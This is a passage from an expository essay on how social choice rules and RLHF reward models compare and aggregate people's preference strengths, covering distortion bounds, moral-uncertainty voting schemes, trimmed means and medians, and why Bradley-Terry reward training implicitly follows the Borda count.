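These figures depend on a normalization. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) notes that without one, no deterministic rule has finite distortion, and that with many voters the best lottery draws an option at random. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (Kizilkaya, Aggarwal and Micha, 2026) shows a similar problem with just two voters who want opposite things. If one voter has x times as much at stake and the rule sides with the other, the loss is a factor of x, which can be arbitrarily large.

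Making everyone's utilities add up to 1 rules out such cases by assumption. Someone who believes that a few residents care a thousand times more than the rest will find the resulting guarantee worthless. The ratio also depends on the arbitrary zero point. If we add 1 to every score in the ten-policy example, nobody's preferences change and Q is still the best policy, but the totals become 81 and 101, so the loss drops from a factor of 21 to about 1.25.

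Another approach treats people and options as points in a space and measures each person's loss by their distance from the chosen option. The best deterministic rule then has a distortion of only 3, however many options there are. But adding the distances treats the same distance as an equal loss for everyone, so the model already assumes a common unit for comparing people.

### Newer results

The classical bounds describe how fast the worst case grows with the number of options, so they are little help with a choice between three policies. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any set of rankings, there is a worst case in which each person values their top few options equally and the rest at 0. This makes exact calculations practical. For small numbers of options, the lottery rules the paper studies do much better than the older bounds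 suggested.

We can use their result to find the worst case for each of the city's policies. Allowing any jokes does worst when all its supporters are indifferent and the objectors care only about a ban, which gives a ratio of about 2.3. The worst ratio for a ban is 8. The ratio for gentle jokes has no upper limit, because everyone may care only about their first choice. A cautious planner who sees only the rankings would therefore allow any jokes. With the residents' actual utilities on a zero-to-one scale, that policy scores 70 and gentle jokes score 77.5, so the planner loses about 10 percent.

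In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) assume that people sometimes rank options in the wrong order, and do so more often when they hardly care. In the evenly split example with two options, the half who are almost indifferent would divide about equally between a and b. Nearly all of the other half would still choose b, so b would win with about three-quarters of the votes. In a large population, these errors make the vote totals reflect how strongly people care.

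In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how closely rankings follow utilities. At β = 5, someone ranks the better of two options higher 99 percent of the time if their utilities differ by 1, but only 62 percent of the time if they differ by 0.1. The distortion of the Borda count is then at most about 5.1, however many options there are, while that of plurality can reach almost 49 with 100 options. In the classical analysis, plurality does better than Borda. The result is relevant to AI systems because An and Du (2026) report in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that common methods of learning from preferences implicitly apply the Borda count.

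The guarantee requires everyone's errors to follow the same β. If some residents answer carelessly, the rule will mistake their carelessness for indifference.

Ge and colleagues instead assume that utilities depend on a limited number of features, d, such as how funny or how respectful a reply is. Each person gives the features weights that add up to 1. If the features of every option are known, the best lottery has a distortion on the order of √d, and the best deterministic rule has a distortion somewhere between d² and d³. This helps when the options are all the replies a chatbot could write, because there may be far fewer features than replies. Adding duplicate replies doesn't weaken the guarantee. But requiring the weights to add up to 1 is another normalization, and the guarantee fails if people care about something the features leave out.

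### Whether ratings are too unreliable to keep

Ratings are the obvious alternative to rankings, which discard how strongly people care. Critics answer that one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 4, so only the order of a person's ratings means anything. Gerasimou cites voting experiments in which the choice of rating scale affected the result. Correcting for each rater's habits doesn't always help. The program chair of a large 2012 machine learning conference tried it on reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

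*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) shows that the critics' conclusion doesn't follow. In its simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer converts a paper's true value into a score on an unknown scale, which need only give better papers higher scores. Neither reviewer has compared the two papers, so a method based on rankings can only guess which is better. Wang and Shah's method usually picks the paper with the higher score, and does so more often when the gap between the scores is larger. It is right more than half the time, whatever the reviewers' scales are.

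Suppose two papers are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and one reviewer reports these values accurately while the other adds 1 to everything. If the generous reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, so the worse paper scores higher. If the generous reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, so the better paper scores higher. The gap is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and the method is more likely to choose the higher-scoring paper when the gap is larger. With one of the suggested formulas, it picks the better paper 33 percent of the time in the first case and 80 percent in the second, which averages to about 57 percent.

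The result holds only if items are assigned to raters at random. The method itself must also be randomized, because Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic method is guaranteed to beat guessing. Comparing the average or median scores of many reviewers doesn't guarantee it either. Raters must be careful enough that their scores match their own rankings, which is more plausible for peer reviewers than for crowd workers who spend a few seconds on each question. When reviewers' scales do agree, the method is less accurate than trusting the higher score. In one simulation, it made 25 percent fewer errors than guessing when reviewers were accurate, but trusting the higher score would have made none. It made 9 percent fewer errors than guessing when one reviewer was biased.

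The more important limit for the chatbot is Wang and Shah's assumption that each paper has one true value, which all reviewers perceive but report differently. Residents who disagree about religious jokes aren't reporting the same value on different scales. Wang and Shah's method also recovers only the order of the papers, not how far apart they are. Their result refutes the argument that arbitrary scales make ratings useless, but it doesn't show how to tell a resident who cares more from one who uses bigger numbers.

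People can give some information about strength without rating every option. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes research on how much adding a few numerical questions to a ranking can reduce distortion. Gerasimou asks for no numbers, only for people to rank the improvements from one option to another. In the city, supporters would say that moving from a ban to gentle jokes matters more to them than moving from gentle jokes to any jokes. Objectors would say that moving from any jokes to gentle jokes matters more than moving from gentle jokes to a ban. Choosing gentle jokes therefore gives everyone the larger of their two improvements, which the Borda count can't detect.

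Gerasimou applies the idea to handing out goods, one to each person. If two people prefer the same one of two goods, it should go to the person who ranks getting it over the other good higher in their own list of improvements, other things being equal. This again requires an assumption about how people compare, namely that places in different people's lists are comparable. With three people and three goods, some allocation always meets the standard, provided nobody's lists contain ties. With more people and goods, the comparisons can form a cycle, so that no allocation meets it.

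## Treating moral theories as voters, and what that supports for people

Much of the case for variance normalization and the Borda count comes from work on a single agent who is unsure which moral theory is right. Developers who apply these rules to a city's residents need to know which of the arguments still hold for people. MacAskill and colleagues compare moral theories to voters so that they can apply results about voting to ethics. In their comparison, maximizing expected choice-worthiness corresponds to maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's utility.

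The analogy between moral theories and voters is imperfect in two ways. An agent has more credence in some theories than in others, so theories need unequal votes, like member states in the European Council. The agent may also face several kinds of theory at once, some of which only rank options, while voting researchers usually assume they have the same sort of information about every voter. AI developers face this second problem too, since they may have detailed ratings from one resident and only a few pairwise choices from another.

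To use the parallel in the other direction, we have to interpret the credence in a theory as the share of a group that endorses it, as *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) does. If 60 of 100 residents are utilitarians and 40 believe in strict rules, the credences are 0.6 and 0.4. But the calculation then takes the strength of each preference from the theories, not from the residents. A resident who would give anything to prevent a lie and one who mildly disapproves of lying each add 0.01 to the weight of the same rule. A developer who wants to know how strongly residents care has to treat each of them as a separate voter with their own utility function.

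### Truth, fairness and honesty

MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected choice-worthiness by comparing moral uncertainty with other kinds of uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know the 1,000th digit of π should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth. They think moral uncertainty should be treated the same way. Someone who is unsure whether chickens count as persons shouldn't have to work out, before deciding what to eat, whether the doubt is about chickens' minds or about what makes something a person.

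This argument doesn't carry over to people. When Ann and Bob disagree about religious jokes, no discovery could show that Ann's interests are real and Bob's were a mistake. A credence of 0.3 in a theory means a 30 percent chance that the theory is right, and if it is wrong, ignoring it does no harm. But if the city allows the jokes when 30 of 100 residents object, all 30 are certain to lose something. The case for adding up residents' utilities therefore needs another basis, such as Harsanyi's theorem or fairness, which we owe to people but arguably not to theories.

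People are also easier to count than theories. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider a scheme that gives each theory a voting budget equal to its credence, where casting v votes uses v² of the budget. A theory with credence 0.4 that forbids an act can cast 0.63 votes against it (the square root of 0.4), and a theory with credence 0.6 that requires the act can cast 0.77 votes for it. If the first theory is then divided into two variants, each with credence 0.2, the variants together cast 0.89 votes and the act loses, although the theories' verdicts on it haven't changed. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid the problem by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence. The problem doesn't arise with residents as long as each person has their own budget.

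Theories are also easier to deal with because they don't exaggerate. Bostrom (2009) suggested a parliament of moral theories as a kind of metaphor. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a small group of delegates could then get its way, so larger groups have a reason to offer it a compromise.

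A real lottery would be dangerous. If an agent drew lots at every step and a disastrous action had a 0.1 percent chance each time, the agent would have a 63 percent chance of taking it within 1,000 steps. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. They point out that real legislators would see through this, but we can stipulate that imaginary ones don't. An AI system could simulate such delegates for a city's residents, but the residents would know how the system worked and could misreport the preferences their delegates were supposed to represent.

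### When a tiny credence decides everything

Maximizing expected choice-worthiness can lead to fanaticism. In the earlier example from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a credence of 0.0001 percent in a near-absolutist view, on which a lie is about as bad as losing 10¹⁰⁰ lives, rules out almost every lie. The same share of a city of a million people is one resident. If developers took that resident's claim about how bad lying is at face value and added it to everyone else's, the chatbot could not lie, even to save the rest of the city.

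The huge stakes are part of the near-absolutist theory, so an agent who dismisses them is betting that the theory is false. A resident who claims to have 10¹⁰⁰ lives' worth of well-being at stake is much harder to believe, and is probably exaggerating or expressing a moral conviction that has little to do with what they stand to lose. This gives developers a reason to cap residents' claims that doesn't apply to a theory's claims. But they still have to decide where to set the cap, which is another choice of scale.

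The moral parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence. But it can lead to cycles when delegates compare the options in pairs, as narrow normalization can. Newberry and Ord cite a 2013 result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every approach to ordinary uncertainty is reckless in the way that fanaticism is, too timid, or inconsistent from one choice to another. This suggests that some problem of this kind is hard to avoid.

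### Trimmed means and medians

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2024) define fanaticism formally and look for rules that avoid it. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50 percent chance that they are home.

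| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

Under utilitarianism, the robot should enter the left room, where it would save two people on average. Under this version of deontology, it should enter the right room, because it must save anyone in immediate danger. Expected choice-worthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though utilitarianism has 99 percent credence.

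Szabo and colleagues say that a group of theories dominates a decision if the rule would rank the actions the same way with only that group, and would rank them differently with only the other theories. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dominate the decision. A rule that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager. Because domination must always be possible, a rule doesn't count as fanatical just because a theory with low credence can break a tie between two with high credence.

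Szabo and colleagues prove that maximizing expected choice-worthiness is Pascalian, and so is maximin. They propose two alternatives.

- *The trimmed mean* sorts the theories by the score they give an action. It drops the lowest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of k, does the same at the top, and averages the rest. With k at 0.1, deontology drops out for both rooms. The left room scores −1 and the right −2, so the robot goes left. This rule is fanatical only for credences above k.
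- *The median* scores each action at the value that has no more than half the credence above it and no more than half below. It isn't fanatical for any credence below one half.

The median's drawback is that a theory with more than half the credence determines every choice, even when the stakes are far higher under another theory. Szabo and colleagues therefore suggest moderate trimming as a compromise.

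Neither rule removes the need for a common scale. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories share both a unit and a zero point, and their rules need more than a sum does. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol score policy X at 6, 5 and 4, and policy Y at 2, 8 and 4. The medians are 5 and 4, so X wins. If we add 10 to both of Ann's scores, her preferences stay the same, but the medians become 5 and 8, and Y wins. X's sum is one point higher in both cases. The medians change because finding them requires comparing the levels of different people's scores.

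Trimming is also harder to justify for people than for moral theories. Suppose we had a common scale, on which religious jokes are worth 1 to each of the 70 supporters and −5 to each of the 30 objectors, while a ban is worth 0 to everyone. The total for the jokes is 70 − 150 = −80, so the ban wins. If we drop the 10 lowest and 10 highest scores, the total is 60 − 100 = −40, and the ban still wins. If we drop 30 at each end, only 40 supporters' scores remain, and the jokes win. An agent may be right to ignore a theory it gives little credence, because the theory is probably false. But the objectors' losses are real, and trimming leaves them out of the total because they are large.

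### Trolley problems in a simulated world

Ecoffet and Lehman ran an early test of how such rules work in an AI agent. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent moved around a small grid while a trolley rolled toward X people. It could divert the trolley toward a bystander by standing on a switch. In some versions, it could also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while deontology counted only those the agent itself harmed. Ecoffet and Lehman varied X from 1 to 10 and tried many divisions of credence between the two theories.

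An agent that acts over time has to consider what each action leads to. Ecoffet and Lehman write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total choice-worthiness that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows the compromise policy. In *variance voting*, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and μᵢ(s) is the average of its scores for the actions available in s. The variance of those scores, averaged over all the situations the agent meets, is σᵢ². The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions. This is a broad form of variance normalization, since each theory has one scale for many decisions.

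It matters that the scores assume the compromise policy will make later decisions. In one version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. When Ecoffet and Lehman computed each theory's scores as if that theory would make all later decisions, utilitarianism voted for the lie and then often lost the vote on the push. In those cases, the agent lied without pushing the man, which was worse than doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism. This almost never happened with the formula above.

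Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with *Nash voting*, which is named after the Nash equilibrium of game theory and is unrelated to Nash welfare. Every theory starts with the same budget and can spend it on votes for or against any action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. They trained each theory as a separate player to get the best results by its own standard.

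In the simplest problem, the agent either switches the trolley, which scores −1 under both theories, or does nothing, which scores −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, where X is the number of people on the track. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won whatever X was. With only one decision, saving any of the budget had no benefit, so both theories used all of it even when little was at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know the second X in advance, the theories saved some of their budget if the first X was low.

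Variance voting responded to the stakes even in a single problem. We can see why by simplifying each problem to one choice between two actions. Over all values of X from 1 to 10, the standard deviation is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With equal credences, the agent switches if (X − 1)/2.6 is greater than 1/0.5, so X must be above about 6.2. The result depends on X only because each theory keeps the same scale across all values of X. If we normalized each problem separately, the theory with more credence would always win.

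A problem with three actions tested whether the methods could find a compromise.

| | Push the man | Switch, hitting 2 people | Do nothing, hitting X people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, switching is close to the best option on both theories, though neither ranks it first. Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never chose switching, because the theory with slightly more credence could always outvote the other and impose its favorite. Nash voting did occasionally choose it when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the players without telling them which opponent they would face. Variance voting chose switching whenever the credences were similar. With ten people on the track and equal credences, the same simplification gives total scores of about −1.5 for switching, −2.8 for pushing and −4.4 for doing nothing.

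Ecoffet and Lehman also show how the two methods are related. Suppose the theories must vote according to their true preferences and can choose only the scale and zero point of their votes. If each vote uses up its square from the budget and the sequence of situations is fixed, the best use of the budget is exactly variance voting. Variance voting does better on stakes and compromise because theories can't vote tactically. A designer can make theories vote honestly, since a program can compute their scores. Residents have to report their own scores, and in a single vote they would have the same reason as the trained players to put their whole budget on their favorite.

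These experiments are small. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version once, and several Nash voting runs never settled, so they reported the result that looked closest to an equilibrium. Variance voting can also fail to settle, because the scales depend on which situations the agent meets, and those depend on its actions. In one constructed example, going one way lowers the first theory's average variance, which gives that theory enough influence to send the agent the other way. There the second theory gains influence and sends it back.

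### An option that neither theory wants

In another version of the problem, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that harmed a large number of people.

| | Switch, hitting 1 person | Do nothing, hitting X people | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Doomsday is by far the worst option on both theories, and the agent never chose it. But in many cases where the agent had switched the trolley under variance voting, it now did nothing. Adding doomsday increases the variance of both theories, but it increases utilitarianism's much more. We can work out the size of the effect for ten people on the track if we again simplify the problem to a single choice.

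| | Without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, utilitarianism | 2.6 | 140 |
| Standard deviation, deontology | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Utilitarian gain from switching, rescaled | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| Deontological loss from switching, rescaled | 2.0 | 0.22 |

Adding doomsday makes utilitarianism's standard deviation about 54 times as large and deontology's only 9 times as large, so utilitarianism loses about five-sixths of its influence relative to deontology. The agent then switches only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 78 percent, up from 37 percent without doomsday. Deontology's score of −10 for doomsday matters as much as utilitarianism's −300. If deontology had scored doomsday at about −58, both standard deviations would have grown in the same proportion, and the agent's choice would have stayed the same.

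Deleting any option that every theory ranks below some other option would solve this problem. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory with very little credence might rank doomsday highly, which would put the option back on the list. This solution is even less useful for a city, because almost any policy will appeal to someone among a million residents.

Doomsday had no effect on Nash voting, presumably because no theory needs to spend votes against an option that nobody supports. Ecoffet and Lehman mention another danger that they didn't test. A theory might create high-stakes situations for its opponents so that they use up their voting budgets. Residents could do the same by proposing policies that their opponents would feel compelled to vote against.

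### Weights that nobody chose, and weights that change

Ecoffet and Lehman's agent had explicit credences in moral theories, which its designers could set from their own beliefs or from a survey. Language models have no explicit credences, but their answers favor some values over others. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of the eight models endorsed diverting the trolley in the standard trolley problem, and one declined to choose. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 moral vignettes that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Models from different companies gave different relative weights to values such as care, fairness and loyalty, and each company's larger models were further from the human answers. Developers who use a model to estimate residents' moral views therefore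 can't assume that it weighs these values as the residents do.

Szabo and Modgil argue that even credences from a good survey shouldn't stay fixed, because some theories are less reliable in some situations. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a supply of scarce insulin. It has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences. The other 0.4 goes to two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. The robot has too little computing power to make good forecasts, so it cuts the weight of any judgment that depends on a forecast to a tenth. It then rescales the weights for each action to sum to 1.

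| | Weight for insulin | Score for insulin | Weight for patient | Score for patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, although both theories rank the insulin higher. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen whenever an agent maximizes expected choice-worthiness with weights adjusted this way. They don't consider it a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when we combine the groups.

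But the result depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, its preferences stay the same, but the insulin wins by 1 to 0. The defense is also weaker when the voters are people. An agent might reasonably overrule two theories if it distrusts the forecasts behind both. But if every resident prefers one policy and the city adopts another, the developers can't justify that choice by saying that some residents' preferences deserved less weight, because they all wanted the same thing.

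## How reward models fix the unit during training

Anyone who uses a range, variance or rank rule explicitly decides how to scale people's preferences. Developers who train a reward model skip that step because the formula they fit to people's choices already contains a unit.

### One point of reward

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Each reply gets a score r, and the probability that a person picks reply A over reply B is

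1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When the scores are equal, the person picks A 50 percent of the time. If A leads by one point, the odds are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so the person picks A 73 percent of the time. With a lead of 2 points it is 88 percent, and with 5 points 99.3 percent. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. But doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities, so the unit is fixed.

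To fit the model, developers ask people to choose between pairs of replies, then adjust the scores to make those choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds log(1 + e^−d) to a penalty, where d is the chosen reply's score minus the other reply's score, and training minimizes the total. When one reply scores 5 points higher, choosing it adds 0.007 to the penalty, and choosing the other reply adds 5.007.

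If we fit the scores to one person at a time, a point measures how consistently that person chooses. Bob likes short replies and picks the shorter of two 99 percent of the time, so his gap is 4.6 points. Ann is comparing two replies about her daughter's medical treatment. She finds them hard to judge and picks the one she would prefer on reflection 60 percent of the time, so her gap is 0.4 points. If we add up these scores, Bob counts as caring eleven times as much about brevity as Ann does about the treatment.

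Researchers often make the probability that a person chooses A over B depend on β × (u(A) − u(B)), where u is the person's utility and β measures how closely their choices follow it. Doubling Ann's utilities and halving her β leaves the probability of each choice the same. We can therefore estimate only the product of the two, however many of her choices we collect.

If β is the same for everyone, Bob's consistency means he cares more than Ann, but if β varies, he may only be more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a high β as a sign that an annotator's choices track the underlying reward closely. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) calls β rationality and lets it depend on the annotator's characteristics. *PEBS* (2026) similarly treats differences in how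 widely annotators spread their ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 as habits to correct. Any of these corrections would also remove real differences in how much people care if those differences show up as consistency or extreme ratings.

### How pooling squeezes strong preferences

Even if consistency does measure how much people care, standard training causes a further problem because it pools everyone's choices and fits one set of scores. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A by 2 points and 40 percent prefer B by 5 points.

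| | Share of people | Preference | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | 60% | A by 2 | 88.1% |
| B's supporters | 40% | B by 5 | 0.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | B by 0.8 on average | 53.1% |

Average utility is 0.8 higher for B than for A, since 0.4 × 5 = 2 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. But A wins 53 percent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.12 points higher than B.

Strong preferences are underweighted because a person can pick their favorite at most 100 percent of the time. Increasing a gap from 2 points to 5 raises the chance of picking the favorite only from 88 to 99.3 percent. Even if B's supporters preferred it by 50 points, A would win 52.8 percent of comparisons.

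The strength of the majority's preference matters much more. If A's supporters pick it more than five times out of six, which takes a gap of 1.6 points, A stays ahead however much B's supporters stand to lose. In the city's choice between allowing and banning religious jokes, the 70 supporters need a gap of only 0.92 points, which means choosing to allow the jokes 71 percent of the time. Below that level, the 30 objectors can win if they object strongly enough.

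The next stage of training can turn a narrow lead into a large difference in behavior. In the idealized version that Halpern and colleagues describe, the tuned model's odds of giving A instead of B are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(k × lead), where k controls how hard developers push toward high scores. If k is 10 and the starting model gave A and B equally often, the lead of 0.12 points makes the tuned model give A 78 percent of the time.

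Aouad and colleagues derive a more general formula for the squeezing. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of a reply's features and that the differences between the replies people compare follow a normal distribution. Standard training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is the chance that the person picks a given reply. For a single comparison, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who picks at random, 0.10 for someone with a gap of 2 points and 0.007 for someone with a gap of 5.

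As a person's preferences grow stronger, their influence on training levels off at a constant instead of falling to zero, because the formula multiplies a shrinking weight by a growing preference. Someone whose gaps are typically 50 points has about twice the influence of someone whose gaps are typically 1 point. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that, in the limit, training ignores the people who care most.

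### Why the ranking is a Borda count

Pooled choices often don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the model requires A to beat C at 6 to 1. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that data fit the model exactly when the odds for every pair are the ratio of two fixed numbers, one for each reply. Votes on the city's three policies don't fit. If residents always pick the policy they prefer, "any jokes" beats "gentle jokes" and "gentle jokes" beats a ban, each with 70 percent of the votes. The model then requires "any jokes" to beat a ban with 84 percent, but it gets only 70.

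The fitted scores have to compromise, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that they follow the Borda count, which ranks replies by their average chance of beating another reply. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, and trace its central identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, no small change in a reply's score can improve the total. This happens only when the scores predict each reply's actual average win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores and the actual win rates put the replies in the same order. For the city, that is the order the Borda count gave earlier, with any jokes first and a ban last.

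Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, in which every pair of replies is equally likely to come up, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models have limited data and have to generalize to replies that nobody has compared, so they match the Borda count only roughly. The result also changes when developers replace a split vote on a pair with the majority's verdict before training, as many do. Halpern and colleagues note that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

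As in any Borda count, the result depends on which options are listed. Here the options are the replies that people compare, which developers usually generate with a language model. Halpern and colleagues point out that such models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Sampling and filtering determine how many paraphrases end up among the options, and that number can change the scores of other answers.

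Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model's ranking of replies still matches average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across replies and follow the same distribution for every reply, and a mild further condition holds. The match can fail when one reply matters a great deal to a few people. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Students from these families would rather read about other things than Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

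Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving those preferences less weight isn't always a mistake.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels say which reply is more helpful and the other half say which is less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. One version of the distributional model did so for 32 percent of the prompts when they used average scores, but for only 13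 percent when they judged each reply by the bottom 1 percent of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

The method is good at detecting disagreement, but it is less clear how developers should use it to settle disagreements between people. If they judged each policy by the bottom 1 percent of its range, the jokes policy would get roughly the score its objectors give it, and a ban would get roughly the score that supporters of the jokes policy give the ban. Choosing between the policies would then require comparable levels as well as comparable units.

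### How much average utility training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible damage in terms of distortion, the worst-case ratio that researchers also use to judge voting rules. In its model, everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. At β = 4.6, someone with a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B picks B by mistake 1 percent of the time.

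For large β, they find the following.

| Method | Distortion with a free choice of replies | Distortion when the model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Standard training | at least about β, at most on the order of β² | can grow exponentially with β |

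Direct preference optimization is a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In that analysis, it has the same distortion as standard training.

An example with β = 5 shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20 percent of people have a utility of 1 for reply A and 0 for every other reply, while 80 percent have 0 for A and 0.1 for every other reply. A's average utility is 0.2, and every other reply's is 0.08. But every reply, including A, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and a slight adjustment to the shares makes the win rates exactly equal. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can then identify A, even with data from infinitely many people.

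Distortion rises with β because people who nearly always pick their favorite reveal little about how strongly they prefer it. When β is close to 0, choices are almost random, but the small departures from 50 percent are nearly proportional to the gaps in utility. The unavoidable distortion then approaches 1, which means no loss.

*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a mix of replies rather than giving each reply a single score. The mix must win at least half the time, on average, against any other mix the language model could adopt. That includes the mix with the highest average utility, which limits how much worse the solution can be. At β = 4.6, its distortion is at most 2.34. This bound covers only the average over the whole population, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out, so it guarantees nothing for the city's objectors as a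 group.

The exponential result comes from a penalty that developers commonly use to keep the tuned model close to the original model. Suppose most people have a utility of 1 for reply C, 0.2 for A and 0 for B, while 2.5 percent have 1 for B and 0 for the others. β is again 5. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, and C easily beats both A and B. The majority prefers A to B, but this barely shows in comparisons with C because most people would almost never pick either one over C. B wins slightly more often against C than A does because the 2.5 percent strongly prefer B, so B gets a higher score than A.

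This would do no harm if the tuned model could give C. But if the starting model almost never gives C, the penalty leaves a choice between A and B, and training favors B even though A's average utility is nearly eight times B's. If we set β to 10 and the majority's utility for A to 0.1, a minority of 0.016 percent is enough to put B ahead, and A's average utility is more than 600 times B's. In these examples, the replies people compare are very different from those the starting model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared replies match the starting model's usual ones.

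Public leaderboards have a related problem. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes on pairs of anonymous replies. Gölz and colleagues' results imply that the top-ranked model could deliver an average utility roughly β times lower than another model on the list. The loss may have no limit if pairs aren't chosen independently at random, and the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

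All these ratios assume a common unit. Utilities must lie between 0 and 1, so nobody's stake can be more than 1, which rules out someone with ten times that much to lose. This limit is weaker than the zero-one rule, since a person's range can be smaller than 1. Because everyone shares the same β, equally consistent choices imply equal gaps in utility between the options.

Suppose that in the first example, the 20 percent who like A instead have a β of 50 and a utility of only 0.1 for A. They make the same choices as before, but A's average utility is now 0.02, a quarter of every other reply's, so A is the worst reply rather than the best. We cannot determine from any choice data which description is right.

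### Proposals that let strength differ

Aouad and colleagues propose the *sign estimator*, which is meant to match which of two replies wins most comparisons between them, but not the size of the majority. This works if disagreement is symmetric, so that for everyone who likes a reply more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. The reply that most people pick then also has the higher average utility.

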